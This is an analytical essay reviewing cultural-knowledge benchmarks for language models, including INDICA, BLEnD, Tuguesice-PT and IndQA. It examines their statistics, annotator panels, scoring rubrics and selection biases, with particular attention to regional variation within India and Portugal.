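| India | 46 | 80.4% | 9 | 76.1% |
| Russia | 30 | 80.0% | 6 | 60.0% |

GPT-5 may know some of the 15 countries' cultures better than others, but its scores are not good evidence of this, even though its score is perfect for the United States and much lower for Russia. A chi-squared test checks whether scores differ by more than chance would produce. By this test, if GPT-5 were equally good at all 15 countries, its scores would still vary at least this much about a third of the time. Llama 3.1's scores range from 51% to 87.5%, and even a spread like that would arise by chance about one time in eight.

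Comparisons between models are much more reliable because they can use every item. Across the 15 countries, GPT-5 answered 88% of questions correctly and Llama 3.1 answered 68%, with margins of error of about three and four points, respectively. GPT-5 scored higher in 14 countries and tied with Llama 3.1 in Poland.

Chiu and colleagues' regional findings vary in reliability for the same reason. They report that GPT-4o beat models from the French company Mistral on European culture and DeepSeek's models on Chinese culture. The European result is probably more reliable because it pools questions from many countries.

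CulturalBench also reports that models did worse on North Africa, South America and the Middle East across most topics. Five countries with 38 questions each make 190 questions, and at scores near 60%, a gap of more than about seven points between them and the rest would be hard to attribute to chance. Splitting those 190 questions among 17 topics leaves about 11 per topic, too few to show that the gap holds across most topics. Agreement among the models adds less support than it seems to, because they all answered the same questions, and a batch of unusually hard questions about Peru would lower every model's score for South America.

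More items would shrink these margins, but the regions would still differ in their mix of topics, which depends on who proposed the items. Religion makes up 23.8% of Israel's 42 items, but another group of Israeli contributors could plausibly have produced a share anywhere from 13% to 39%, even if each item were an independent choice of topic.

Reweighting the topics to a common mix would make regions more comparable, but it would need a reliable score for each topic. A score of 60% on Israel's 10 religion items has a margin of error of about 30 points.

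## INDICA: how far five regions of India share the same customs

CulturalBench usually drops customs on which Indians disagree, because its majority filter treats the country as one group. If the disagreement follows geography, asking each region separately would recover these customs, since northerners might agree on one answer and southerners on another. In *Common to Whom?*, Madhusudan, More and colleagues (2026) built a benchmark called INDICA to see how often this happens. They asked people in the North, South, East, West and Centre of India the same questions, compared the answers, and then tested eight models on them.

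### Where the questions and answers came from

The domains come from the Outline of Cultural Materials, a catalogue of more than 700 subcategories that anthropologists use to compare societies. Madhusudan and colleagues chose eight: personal relations, education, clothing, food, communication, finance, festivals and rituals, and traffic. They left out the catalogue's categories for marriage, family and law.

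GPT-4 then proposed topics, and the researchers kept 39. They wrote three to eight sample questions for each topic, had GPT-4 write more in the same style, and removed vague or repetitive ones. This left 611 questions, such as "What is the most common gift given to new parents?" Even before anyone votes, the list leans towards settled customs, because the researchers had asked GPT-4 for topics on which at least 70% of a cultural group would agree.

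Five annotators from each region, recruited through Prolific, answered all 611 questions in their own words. Each had lived in their region for more than half their life. Each annotator completed 41 forms that took 20 to 67 minutes apiece, or roughly 14 to 46 hours in total.

A region got a gold answer if at least four of its five annotators gave equivalent answers. GPT-4o first classified whether answers were equivalent, and two of the researchers checked every case against the raw replies. They then compared the regions, and counted two gold answers as the same only if they described exactly the same practice. For example, they counted a difference if the gold answer for celebration fabric was silk in one region and silk and cotton in another.

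### From 611 questions to 52

| | Questions | Share of the 515 |
|---|---|---|
| Asked | 611 | |
| Agreed answer in at least one region | 515 | 100% |
| Agreed answer in all five regions | 132 | 25.6% |
| Same answer in all five regions | 52 | 10.1% |

The abstract reports that only 39.4% of questions produced agreement across all five regions. This is 52 of the 132 questions for which every region has a settled custom. Because the abstract gives the size of the benchmark as 515 questions, a reader would take the percentage to mean about 203 of them.

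INDICA found a nationwide custom for 10.1% of all the questions in the benchmark, but the regions don't necessarily differ on the other 90%. On 80 questions (15.5%), all five regions had a gold answer and the answers were not all the same. On the remaining 383, at least one region had no gold answer. Some of those 383 show differences between the regions that had one, but others may have missed nationwide agreement by a single vote.

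(An appendix gives a different count, with 49 unanimous answers out of 106, or 46.2%. The paper does not explain the discrepancy.)

Agreement varies widely by domain. Madhusudan and colleagues calculate the domain rates from all 515 questions, so the right comparison is 10.1%, not the headline 39.4%, which would make even the highest rate look low.

| | Same answer in all five regions | Questions | Rate |
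|---|---|---|---|
| Traffic and transport | 12 | 53 | 22.6% |
| Education | 8 | 58 | 13.8% |
| Clothing | 8 | 59 | 13.6% |
| Communication | 6 | 47 | 12.8% |
| Personal relations | 9 | 86 | 10.5% |
| Finance | 4 | 53 | 7.5% |
| Food | 3 | 50 | 6.0% |
| Festivals and rituals | 2 | 109 | 1.8% |

Madhusudan and colleagues attribute the traffic result to nationwide standardisation. One question, for example, was whether cars may have tinted windows, and respondents in all five regions said no. Their answers reflect knowledge of the law more than a shared custom.

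The festival result partly reflects how GPT-4o was told to handle names. It had to treat Pongal and Lohri as different answers, although both are harvest festivals, and do the same with two regional names for a pregnancy ceremony. Some of the differences are clearly in the customs themselves. When asked about harvest games, respondents from the South named Jallikattu, in which people try to hold on to a bull, while those from Central India named kite flying.

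### How much of the variation is regional

Madhusudan and colleagues conclude that cultural commonsense "is not national—it is regional". The claim that it is not national could be wrong if the regional differences were an accident of small panels. Even if all five regions had the same split between two customs, random panels of five would sometimes settle on different answers. Under the four-of-five rule, this happens most often when the split is about 72/28, and even then it affects only about 1.4% of questions, or roughly eight of the 611. INDICA found 80 differences, so chance in drawing the panels can't account for most of them.

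The strict matching rule accounts for more. The gold answers on gifts for new parents were jewellery in the North, bangles in the South, clothes in the East and West, and jewellery and sweets in Central India. INDICA treats these as four different practices, even though the North, South and Central India all give some form of jewellery. According to the appendix, GPT-4o found a practice shared by all five regions for 75 of 106 questions (71%), and the researchers cut this to 49. Some of the 26 they removed must have been GPT-4o's mistakes, but others were probably partial overlaps of this kind, because GPT-4o was told to count any shared element as agreement.

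Requiring all five regions to match also makes India look more divided than comparing two regions does. On questions where both regions in a pair had a gold answer, agreement ranged from 60.1% (South and East) to 68.3% (North and Central). If each region followed a nationwide custom on 80% of questions, and departed from it independently on the rest, two regions would share the custom 64% of the time and all five would share it 33% of the time. Those figures are close to INDICA's. With ten regions, each still following the custom on 80% of questions, all ten would share it only 11% of the time.

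The second half of the conclusion, that customs are regional, has weaker support. Five panels answering 611 questions could have produced 3,055 gold answers, but they produced 1,630. In the other 47% of cases, five people from the same region did not agree on what people in their region do. Small panels explain part of this, since a custom that 80% of people follow in every region would produce a gold answer in all five only 22% of the time. Much of the rest may come from differences between states, religions or families within a region.

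A direct test of whether customs are regional would be to check whether two annotators from the same region agree noticeably more often than two from different regions. Madhusudan and colleagues have the answers needed for this comparison but don't report it.

East India had the least internal agreement, with a gold answer for 276 of the 515 questions (53.6%), compared with 326 to 354 in the other regions. Madhusudan and colleagues suggest that the East is more diverse, which may be true. But the same five people answered every question, so one annotator who often misread the questions or gave very short replies would also have lowered the region's count. Distinguishing between these explanations would require a second panel.

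### Twenty-five people as India

INDICA's five regions follow the groupings in two medical reviews, one on blood groups and the other on neural tube defects. Its South covers five states and three union territories, so a panel of five annotators cannot include someone from each. At least four of the five must have named Jallikattu, a Tamil custom, for it to become the gold answer. The southern panel probably had strong ties to Tamil Nadu, and its answers may fit Kerala or Telangana less well. INDICA found that national benchmarks use one label for several groups, and its own regional labels have the same problem on a smaller scale.

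Religion raises the same difficulty. The sample questions about what people offer to deities and which lamps they light suit Hindu households better than Muslim or Christian ones. If a religious minority makes up 15% of a region, a random panel of five has a 44% chance of including no one from that minority.

Madhusudan and colleagues acknowledge that Prolific over-represents English-speaking Indians with internet access, and that customs may vary by religion, caste and gender, and between town and country. INDICA doesn't separate answers by any of these, so a difference between two regions could come from the religion or class of the ten people who answered. Rural customs may also be missing from all five panels. That would tend to make the regions look more alike than they are, because educated city-dwellers probably share more habits across India than villagers do.

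### Full credit and half credit when the question names a region

For the first model test, Madhusudan and colleagues named the region in each question ("In South India, what is the most common gift given to new parents?") and asked for a one-sentence answer. They asked one question for each of the 1,630 gold answers, and each model answered every question 30 times. Google's Gemini 3 Flash judged the answers, giving one point for a correct answer, half a point for a partially correct one and nothing for a wrong one.

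The eight models, all from 2024 and 2025, were fully correct 13.4% to 20.9% of the time. With half credit included, they scored 49.5% to 52.6%. These are four of them:

| | Fully correct | Wrong | Score, partial credit 0.3 | Score, partial credit 0.5 | Score, partial credit 0.7 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-VL | 20.9% | 17.8% | 39.3% | 51.6% | 63.8% |
| Grok-4 Fast | 19.6% | 14.5% | 39.4% | 52.6% | 65.7% |
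| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 14.1% | 10.6% | 36.7% | 51.7% | 66.8% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 13.4% | 11.3% | 36.0% | 51.1% | 66.1% |

The ranking of the eight models changes with the credit given for a partially correct answer, although Madhusudan and colleagues describe it as stable. The scores stay within four points of one another. When a partially correct answer is worth 0.7, Claude comes first and Qwen sixth. At 0.3, Qwen is second and Claude ties with Mistral Large for fifth. Qwen had both the most fully correct answers and the most wrong ones.

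The judge's instructions account for much of the low rate of full marks. The judge must mark an answer as only partially correct if it adds anything that the gold answer lacks, even if the addition is accurate. The instructions list regional variations as an example of such an addition, although the benchmark was built to show that customs vary. One question was whether pupils stay in the same classroom while teachers rotate. A model's answer that they usually do, but that some secondary schools move pupils for specialised subjects, got half a point.

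Madhusudan and colleagues examined 100 of Claude's partially correct answers and found that 89 were wrong only in saying too much, and one only in saying too little. If all such additions were true, Claude would have been fully correct about 81% of the time instead of 14%. Some were not true, or at least not what the annotators had in mind. For example, when asked which religious holidays require people in West India to avoid certain colours, Claude added the new moon, mourning periods, Tuesdays and Saturdays, while the gold answer was that people avoid black on auspicious holidays. The share of sound answers is therefore between 14% and 81%, and we can't narrow that range using the published scores.

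The scores of 13.4–20.9% mostly measure how often a model gives the panel's answer without adding anything else, so they are a poor estimate of how much the models know about Indian customs.

### Which region's answer models choose when none is named

The questions in the second test do not name a region. Madhusudan and colleagues took the 79 questions on which at least three regions had different gold answers and turned them into multiple-choice items about "Indian cultural practices". Each option was the custom of one or more regions, but the items did not show which regions. When a model chose an option that two regions shared, each region got half the credit.

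| | Average share of choices | Average ratio to random choice | Range across the eight models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Central | 26.9% | 1.37 | 1.25–1.46 |
| North | 23.7% | 1.21 | 1.14–1.32 |
| South | 18.5% | 0.88 | 0.79–0.95 |
| East | 15.2% | 0.82 | 0.70–1.00 |
| West | 15.0% | 0.73 | 0.63–0.86 |

On average, models chose Central Indian answers 30–40% more often than expected and North Indian answers 21% more often, although the abstract gives 30–40% for both regions.

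Madhusudan and colleagues report that every model's choices differ from random choice with p < 0.001. Their chi-squared test treats 79 questions answered 30 times each as about 2,370 independent observations, but repeating a question only shows how consistent a model is and adds no new customs to the sample. If a model always gave the same answer, its 30 runs would provide no more information than one, and the test statistic should be divided by 30. The largest statistic, Qwen's, would then fall from 209 to 7.0, below the 9.5 needed for significance at the 5% level, so no model would reach significance. Real models vary their answers somewhat, which makes this correction too harsh, but the published p-values are far too small.

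All eight models lean the same way, but as with CulturalBench's regional findings, this adds little because they all answered the same questions.

A model might also choose the northern or central answer without favoring either region. Suppose that North and Central India share a custom and the other three regions each have their own. The item asks about India, so the shared custom is a reasonable answer. A model that always picks it gives North and Central half a point each, four times what they would get if the model chose randomly among the four options. North and Central agree more often than any other pair, so this should raise their scores the most. It can't be the whole explanation, because West India agrees with Central and North India nearly as often (65.0% and 63.7%), and models chose its answers least often.

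Madhusudan and colleagues blame the training data. Hindi, spoken mainly in the North and Centre, has 10 to 100 times as much text on the web as languages such as Assamese, Odia and Kannada. They also cite the influence of Bollywood, which they place in North and Central India, but the industry is based in Mumbai, on the west coast, in the region that models chose least. Hindi films may still spread northern customs, but the test doesn't show that they do.

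In the first test, when the question named a region, each model's full-marks rate differed by only three to five points between regions, which suggests that any default is not simply due to a lack of knowledge about the East and West. Indian users can name a region, but most probably won't think to when asking about a wedding gift. *Evaluating Regional Bias in LLMs From Abstract Stereotype to Concrete Social Decision-Making* (2026) counts INDICA among a small group of studies on bias within countries, and objects that each examines only one form of it. INDICA's multiple-choice test has that limit too, because it doesn't test how a model would advise someone.

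### State facts in SANSKRITI

*IndoCulture* (2024) covered regions within a single country before INDICA did. Local people wrote and checked its questions about eleven Indonesian provinces. *CARTE* (Almeida Carneiro, Xypolopoulos and colleagues, 2026) contains 3,132 questions about the 13 regions of mainland France and Corsica, and models' performance on it differed from one region to another. Unlike these two benchmarks, INDICA uses the same questions in every region, which makes it possible to count how often the answers match.

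*SANSKRITI* (Maji, Kumar and colleagues, 2025) had already covered all 28 Indian states and 8 union territories with 21,853 multiple-choice questions. Forty annotators wrote the questions from sources such as Wikipedia, the *Times of India* and a travel site. The most common subjects were tourism, festivals and history. GPT-4o scored 87%.

The different questions can explain the gap between that result and the 13–21% on INDICA. SANSKRITI asks which state is known for a dance, or what a word means, and offers four options. INDICA asks what people do and counts only the panel's answer as correct. A model could easily know that Chhattisgarh is famous for a harvest dance without knowing what a family there gives to new parents.

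SANSKRITI's questions are also based on the assumption that each custom belongs to one state. Travel sites describe how Kerala differs from Punjab, but not what Keralites disagree about, so the benchmark can measure knowledge of what each region is known for but not how widely people share a custom.

Even so, its results show that a good national score can hide poor regional ones. Qwen2-1.5B, a very small model, chose the right country for a custom 90% of the time but the right state only 51%. Maji and colleagues also found that models did worse on north-eastern states such as Sikkim and Tripura, and on Bihar and Jharkhand, than on Delhi and Maharashtra. Maharashtra is in the west, so models may do well on questions about it but still leave out western customs when asked about India in general.

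### One written language, five societies

A shared language can hide differences, just as a shared nationality can. In a coffee shop in Singapore or Malaysia, a customer who orders a "kick-ball" in Chinese wants Milo, a chocolate malt drink. *RegioZH* (Zheng, Wu and colleagues, 2026) contains 2,607 questions about expressions like this from Mainland China, Taiwan, Hong Kong, Singapore and Malaysia. Three annotators from each place wrote the questions, and three linguists checked them. A model has to pick every correct option and no others.

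Eleven models averaged 60.9% on Taiwan's questions and 31.5% on Singapore's. People scored between 78% and 86% in all five places, including 79.5% in Singapore, so the Singaporean questions were not much harder for people who knew the local usage.

But about a third of the gap between Taiwan and Singapore comes from the form of the questions. The number of correct options per question varies by place, which affects how hard it is to get the whole set right. When Zheng and colleagues adjusted for this, the gap narrowed from 29.4 points to 19.1, with Taiwan averaging 58.8% and Singapore 39.7%. Hong Kong fell to last place, with 35.2%.

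Hong Kong's low average also depends on which models took the test. Its questions are mostly in written Cantonese, and three of the eleven models scored between 6% and 10%, close to the 7% expected from guessing. DeepSeek-V3.1 scored 80.8%, about the same as people. No model came near people's scores on Singapore's questions, where the best model, GPT-5.1, scored 57.7%. Zheng and colleagues tried telling five models to answer as an expert on the region, which raised their Singapore scores by only about four points on average.

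These five societies have separate governments, school systems and media, so the gap between them is weak evidence of how much customs vary within one country. RegioZH also uses different questions for each place. It can show that a model does better on Taiwanese usage than on Singaporean usage, but it cannot be used to count the customs that Taiwan and Singapore share. INDICA allows that count for the regions of India.

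## BLEnD and its Portuguese critics: one set of questions for every country, or questions written from inside

Myung and colleagues built BLEnD by asking one list of questions in 16 countries and regions, as INDICA later did in five regions. A group at two Portuguese universities now argues that a shared list is a poor test of how well a model fits any one culture, and has built a dataset for Portugal on nearly opposite principles.

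### How 500 questions became 52,557

At least two people from each place wrote questions about daily life there, 10 to 15 for each of BLEnD's six domains. Their instructions discouraged plain facts, yes-or-no questions and stereotyped subjects, such as who looks after the children at home. Myung and colleagues then deleted duplicates and questions that could apply to only one country, including those that contained a local name. A question about the Iranian custom of taarof would almost certainly have been removed. Even at ten questions per domain, the 16 places would have produced 960 questions, and only 500 remained, so at least 48% were deleted.

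BLEnD turned the remaining questions into templates, such as "What is a common snack for preschool kids in your country?", and replaced "your country" with the name of each place. Native speakers translated the questions, and five local people answered each one in a few words. Unlike a translated exam, which keeps its original answers, BLEnD therefore has separate answers for each place. When asked for the most popular indoor sport, most panelists from China said table tennis, most from Azerbaijan said chess, and most from Assam said ludo.

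The 500 questions are in both English and a local language for fourteen places, and in English only for the United States and the United Kingdom. That makes 15,000 short-answer questions in 13 languages. The other 37,557 questions are multiple-choice and all in English.

For each multiple-choice item, Myung and colleagues used the most common answer as the correct option and drew the wrong options from answers that at least two people had given elsewhere. Four Americans named hot dogs as a popular street food, so an American item could offer hot dogs alongside Algerian couscous, Azerbaijani doner kebab and North Korean tofu rice. Tacos could not be a wrong option, because one American had named them too. This avoids penalising a model for picking a minority custom, provided that GPT-4, which compared the answers, correctly matched them. But a model can choose the right option just by associating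 hot dogs with America, which it could learn from a stereotype.

BLEnD also includes a separate item for every possible set of three wrong answers to a question, so a question with ten usable wrong answers yields 120 items. Iran's 2,135 holiday items come from at most 92 questions, so they contain far less information about Iran than 2,135 separate questions would.

### Scores from 2024, and the panels behind them

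GPT-4 did best of the 16 models that Myung and colleagues tested. These are some of its short-answer scores, with the average number of different answers that the key accepts per question:

| | Asked in the local language | Asked in English | Accepted answers per question |
|---|---|---|---|
| United States | 83.2% | 83.2% | 4.38 |
| Spain | 79.0% | 67.9% | 3.89 |
| South Korea | 81.0% | 69.7% | 2.83 |
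| Indonesia | 77.5% | 70.0% | 4.25 |
| West Java | 55.8% | 55.7% | 3.10 |
| Assam | 49.1% | 54.1% | 4.65 |
| Ethiopia | 25.9% | 46.0% | 2.55 |

The gap in scores between the United States and Ethiopia is 57 points when the questions about Ethiopia are asked in Amharic but 37 when they are asked in English, so about a third of it comes from the language rather than a lack of information about Ethiopian life. Across all the models, scores were higher in the local language than in English when the web has a lot of text in that language, as with Spanish and Chinese, and lower when it has little.

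The length of the answer key also affects scores, since the key for the United States accepts more answers than the one for Ethiopia. This can't account for most of the gap, because South Korea's key is nearly as short as Ethiopia's and GPT-4 scored 81% there.

BLEnD is less tied to national labels than most benchmarks because it includes the regions of West Java, Assam and Northern Nigeria. West Java is especially useful because it can be compared with Indonesia, which has its own panel. The two panels' answers overlapped more than those of almost any other pair, yet GPT-4 scored 14 points lower on West Java than on Indonesia, even in English. It often answered questions about West Javan food with *seblak*, a well-known local dish, whatever the question was.

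The West Java panel, however, consisted of five people under 30. Eight of the 16 places, including West Java, had only five annotators each. All five from Ethiopia were men, and all five from Assam were women. Three of the five North Koreans had spent less than half their lives in North Korea. The other eight places had 40 to 119 annotators each, but these larger panels were not typical either. Of the 59 Chinese annotators, 58 had spent part of their lives outside China, and more than half had a master's degree or a doctorate. Myung and colleagues acknowledge that annotators sometimes came from a single locality and may not represent their countries.

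*BLEnD-Vis* (2025), a version of BLEnD with pictures, reuses 313 of its templates in the same 16 places. *SemEval-2026 Task 7* (Ousidhoum, Myung and colleagues, 2026), a research competition, extended the benchmark to 33 pairs of language and culture. On the new datasets, GPT-4.1 averaged 92.7% in multiple choice and 59.5% in short answers. The short-answer score is low partly because of the automatic scoring, which matches words. When one team had people re-mark its Persian short answers, they rated the system 18 points higher than the automatic scoring had. An error of that size would more than account for the ten points by which GPT-4 scored lower on Iran than on the United States in 2024.

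The original questions have been public since 2024, and Ousidhoum and colleagues suspect that developers have trained some newer models on them. One team scored 97.8% on the old Ethiopian questions in Amharic but averaged 59.5% on the new datasets. Most other teams scored between 10% and 51% on those Ethiopian questions, so any such training did not help every system. High scores on the old questions are now weak evidence of cultural knowledge.

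Another team, which came third in multiple choice, told its models to favour nationally prominent customs wherever regions differ. That suits an answer key built on the most popular answer, but it doesn't suit users from regions with different customs.

### Four objections

In *Progressing beyond Art Masterpieces or Touristic Clichés*, the Portuguese critics António Branco and colleagues object to questions such as what young people in Spain usually drink at a nightclub. The answer has to be a generic sentence, a loose generalisation that allows exceptions. People generalise differently, so they won't agree on one answer, and Branco and colleagues think the answers tend towards what looks picturesque to outsiders.

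Some of BLEnD's evidence fits this worry. Myung and colleagues examined a sample of GPT-4's wrong answers and classed 48% of those for Ethiopia as stereotypical. But the scorer had marked those answers wrong, so the questions exposed the model's stereotypes without rewarding them. The short-answer key also accepts several generalisations at once. The objection is stronger against multiple-choice items such as the one about hot dogs.

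A question written for one country can also be irrelevant in another. BLEnD's Chinese set includes a question about the main dish at Thanksgiving, which people in China don't celebrate. Myung and colleagues partly anticipated this problem by letting annotators mark a question as not applicable to their culture. A single such mark removed the question from the multiple-choice part for all 16 places. This keeps the Thanksgiving question out of the Chinese test, but it also keeps an American holiday out of the American test. Such a rule will remove more of each place's own customs as more places share a list.

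Branco and colleagues also object to naming the country in the question. People talking to a chatbot don't usually add "in Spain", and Branco and colleagues argue that the phrase helps the model and hides how it answers without it. *Mitigating Cross-Lingual Cultural Inconsistencies in LLMs via Consensus-Driven Preference Optimisation* (2026) describes an experiment that removed the country from BLEnD's multiple-choice questions. Hot dogs, couscous and tofu rice are then each correct somewhere, so the model's choice shows which place it assumes, much as in INDICA's test without region names.

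The last objection is to other datasets, which ask about a country's history, geography or literature. Because the answers are on the web and every developer trains on it, models get similarly high scores. On one such dataset for Chinese and Spanish culture, most of the 11 models scored between 70% and 90%. Branco and colleagues add that a fact about a country isn't necessarily part of its culture. Most Portuguese people live in buildings of three to seven floors, but they don't think of this as part of being Portuguese.

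### Fifteen rules for writing from inside

To avoid these faults, Branco and colleagues wrote 15 rules for annotators who had grown up in the culture and still live in it. The rules deliberately leave "culture" undefined, so that the writers decide what belongs to it. Seven concern form (a question must be short and factual, for instance), five concern the insider's point of view, and three are meant to help the dataset separate models. These are some of them, with the examples that annotators received:

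| Rule | Rejected question | Accepted question |
|---|---|---|
| Only one answer is possible | The main form of public transport in large cities | The year of the republican revolution |
| Anyone who grew up and went to school in Portugal knows the answer | The founder of the newspaper *Diário de Notícias* | The first king |
| The question doesn't mention Portugal and avoids proper names | The Portuguese city known as the "Venice of Portugal" | The year of the republican revolution |
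| Ideally, ChatGPT gets it wrong | The athlete known as the "black panther" | The year of the first legislative elections after the dictatorship |
| Other Portuguese-speaking countries would give a different answer | The name of the dictatorship that ruled for most of the 20th century | When the most recent democratic regime began |

Nine undergraduates aged 19 to 25 independently wrote the questions for Tuguesice-PT after a trial round. A separate team of adjudicators removed duplicates and checked the rest against the rules. One rejected example gave 1761 as the date slavery was abolished, but Portugal banned only the trade that year; the accepted answer is 1869. The final dataset has 327 questions and answers. Branco and colleagues share it only with people who justify their request, to keep it out of training data.

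The accepted examples are odd choices for critics of encyclopaedic questions, since any encyclopaedia gives the first king and the year of the revolution. They rest on the reasonable idea that a people shares a stock of references that outsiders lack. But a rule that allows only one possible answer excludes questions about most everyday customs, including what people eat for breakfast or bring to a dinner. Under these rules a writer should not propose such questions, whereas CulturalBench's majority filter at least let them reach a vote.

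### What the Portuguese scores separate

For comparison, Branco and colleagues built BLEnD-PT by translating 232 BLEnD questions by machine and correcting them by hand. They tested seven models on both sets, including two pairs that each matched a general Llama model with a version of Gervásio, the same model trained further on Portuguese. Branco helped build Gervásio. Each model answered once from the question alone and once after being told to answer as a person born and raised in Portugal and to assume that the question was about Portugal.

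| | Tuguesice-PT, question alone | Tuguesice-PT, told to assume Portugal | BLEnD-PT, question alone | BLEnD-PT, told to assume Portugal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 35.8% | 77.7% | 55.2% | 54.7% |
| Gervásio 70B | 39.8% | 60.9% | 51.7% | 53.4% |
| Llama 70B | 25.7% | 63.3% | 50.0% | 51.3% |
| Gervásio 8B | 11.3% | 38.5% | 41.8% | 42.7% |
| Llama 8B | 9.8% | 40.4% | 40.5% | 44.0% |

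When the models are prompted with only the question, the larger Gervásio beats its Llama counterpart by 14.1 points on Tuguesice-PT but by only 1.7 on BLEnD-PT. Branco and colleagues conclude that their rules produce a dataset that better distinguishes specialised models from general ones. The 14.1-point gap amounts to 46 questions, well beyond what chance would explain. Results from the smaller pair of models don't support the conclusion, since Gervásio leads by five questions out of 327 on Tuguesice-PT and three out of 232 on BLEnD-PT.

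Gervásio's advantage disappears when the models are told that the questions are about Portugal. Llama then answers eight more questions correctly in the larger pair and six more in the smaller one, differences small enough to be chance. That one instruction raises Llama's score by 38 points. Gervásio therefore does not appear to contain more knowledge about Portugal than Llama, but it is more likely to interpret a question in Portuguese as being about Portugal.

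Such a default would help a user in Lisbon who doesn't think to name the country. Branco and colleagues are right that BLEnD can't detect it, because its questions already name the country. The same default would be a fault for a user in São Paulo. Brazil became a republic in 1889 and Portugal in 1910, so a model asked in Portuguese for the year, with no country given, can't be sure which country is meant. Brazil has about twenty times as many people as Portugal, so 1889 is arguably the better guess. The rule that answers must differ between Portuguese-speaking countries means that a model that guesses Brazil loses the point.

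The rule about ChatGPT may also have widened the gap. If ChatGPT fails a question by answering for Brazil, Llama probably does too, while Gervásio is less likely to. Writers who looked for such questions would have given Gervásio an advantage. Branco and colleagues don't report how often the writers followed this rule.

The Portuguese critics also take the lower scores on Tuguesice-PT as a sign that it will stay useful for longer. That holds only when the prompt doesn't name the country. When told to assume Portugal, Gemini scored 77.7% on Tuguesice-PT and 54.7% on BLEnD-PT, so the BLEnD-PT questions were harder. Some of that difficulty is probably artificial, because the adjudicators supplied the BLEnD-PT answers themselves, without a panel like BLEnD's. A reply that many Portuguese people would give could therefore be marked wrong.

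### Nine students as Portugal

Even a dataset that separates models perfectly need not represent a culture. A quiz on Lisbon's tram routes might separate them very well.

Tuguesice-PT had nine local authors, more than BLEnD had for most places (its minimum was two), but all nine were students of about the same age. If they contributed equally, each student's interests determined about 36 questions, or 11% of the score. Retired people or emigrants' families might have asked about different things. The adjudicators then decided which questions met the rules, so the university team made selections at two stages.

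A simple way to check the rule that everyone schooled in Portugal should know the answer is to ask Portuguese adults of different ages and regions the questions. Branco and colleagues report no human scores, so a reader can't tell whether 40% is far below an ordinary Portuguese person's score or close to it. If older people knew one set of answers and younger people another, dropping the disputed questions would repeat the majority filter's mistake.

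Branco and colleagues don't expect differences of this kind to matter much. They reject survey-based tests that group answers by class and education because, they argue, what a group regards as its culture is mostly shared across those divisions. Their example is fado, the Portuguese song tradition, which they say people of every education level love. That may well be true of fado, but INDICA's results suggest that many customs are less widely shared.

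### When a comparison needs the same questions

Myung and colleagues defend the shared list because it allows direct comparison between cultures. Write s(q, c) = 1 if a model answers question q correctly for country c, and 0 if it doesn't. When two countries share the same set Q of questions, the difference between their scores is

S(c₁) − S(c₂) = (1/|Q|) × Σ [s(q, c₁) − s(q, c₂)], summed over all questions q in Q

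Each question is compared with itself, so the mix of subjects can't cause the difference. Suppose instead that Angolan students wrote their own counterpart to Tuguesice-PT, and a model scored 60% on it and 40% on the Portuguese set. The model might know Angola better, or the Angolan students might have written easier questions, and we couldn't tell which from the scores alone.

Asking every country the same questions removes one source of differences in BLEnD's scores, but answer keys of different lengths, differences between annotator panels, and scorers that work better in some languages than in others can still affect them. The multiple-choice part also loses much of the advantage of shared questions, because the same question can produce more items for one country than for another. Averaging the items within each question, and then across questions, would restore that advantage.

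Choosing between models for one country doesn't require questions shared with other countries, because every model answers the same local questions. A company that serves Portuguese customers would learn more from questions written in Portugal, as long as it tested the models both with and without naming the country. An organisation that wants to know which countries a model serves worst needs the same questions for every country, though these will miss whatever is peculiar to each place.

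That loss grows when a shared list is used in places whose people had no part in writing it. For the 2026 extension, panels from Ireland, the Basque Country and Sweden, among others, answered questions written elsewhere. Adding a separately scored set of local questions for each place would let those panels ask about their own customs while keeping the common list intact for comparison.

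## IndQA: expert questions chosen because models failed them

OpenAI's *Introducing IndQA* (2025) describes a benchmark of 2,278 questions about Indian culture that 261 Indian experts wrote and reviewed. The questions cover ten domains, including food, everyday life, law and ethics, and architecture. The experts wrote natively in 12 languages, including English and Hinglish, a mixture of Hindi and English. By contrast, nine students wrote the questions in Tuguesice-PT, and paid online annotators supplied the answers for INDICA.

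OpenAI asked the experts for difficult questions tied to their own regions and specialties. It then tested the questions on its strongest models of the time: GPT-4o, o3, GPT-4.5 and, for part of the set, GPT-5. It kept only the questions that most of these models failed to answer acceptably. OpenAI dropped the rest, whereas CulturalBench's contributors could revise a question that a chatbot got right.

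### Marking an answer against a rubric

IndQA has no answer options. The model writes a free answer, and a model judge marks it against a rubric, which is a list of criteria that experts wrote for that one question. Each criterion names something a good answer should include or avoid, and carries a number of points. If w(i) is the points for criterion i, and m(i) is 1 when the answer meets it and 0 when it doesn't, the score is

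score = Σ w(i) × m(i) / Σ w(i), summed over all criteria i

A hypothetical question about a wedding custom might award five points for naming the custom, three for explaining its meaning and two for mentioning that some communities do it differently. An answer that only names the custom would score 50%, and so would one that explains the meaning and mentions the variation but gets the name wrong.

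For a custom on which people differ, this is clearly better than a single gold answer. An expert can award points for knowing about the difference, while INDICA's judge deducted points for mentioning it. The average is harder to interpret, though. A model that scores 35% may have answered about a third of the questions perfectly or earned about a third of the points on every question, and those two models would be very different to use.

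The judge can also add errors. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) tested what happens when one model's answers serve as the answer key for others. The judging model overrated models less accurate than itself, especially those from the same company, because it marked shared mistakes as correct. The risk is smaller for IndQA because its judge grades against the experts' criteria, but if a criterion were vague, the grade would depend on what the judge model treats as correct.

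### Two equal models, one of them in the filter

Suppose models A and B each answer 60% of 1,000 questions correctly, and their errors are independent. A's builder keeps only the 400 questions that A failed. B still has a 60% chance of answering each one correctly, so it scores about 60%. A scores zero if it repeats its earlier answers, and near zero if it varies them only a little. The filtered benchmark therefore shows a gap of about 60 points between two models that were equally accurate on the full set.

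Real models fail many of the same questions, which shrinks the gap. Write φ for the correlation between A's and B's results: 0 if their errors are independent, 1 if they fail exactly the same questions. When both have accuracy p on the full set, B's expected score on A's failures is

p × (1 − φ)

| Of A's 400 failures, B also fails | φ | B's score | A's score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 160 | 0 | 60% | 0% |
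| 240 | 1/3 | 40% | 0% |
| 320 | 2/3 | 20% | 0% |
| 400 | 1 | 0% | 0% |

Kim and colleagues found that when two models on a leaderboard of 71 both answered a four-option question wrongly, they chose the same wrong option about 60% of the time, against the 33% expected from guessing. Agreement was higher between models from the same company and between more accurate models, even those from different companies. The study's figures don't show how often two models fail on the same question, but models that tend to choose the same wrong answers probably tend to fail on the same questions too. Selecting questions that OpenAI's models failed should therefore lower a new OpenAI model's score more than a new Google model's, and should lower every strong model's score to some extent.

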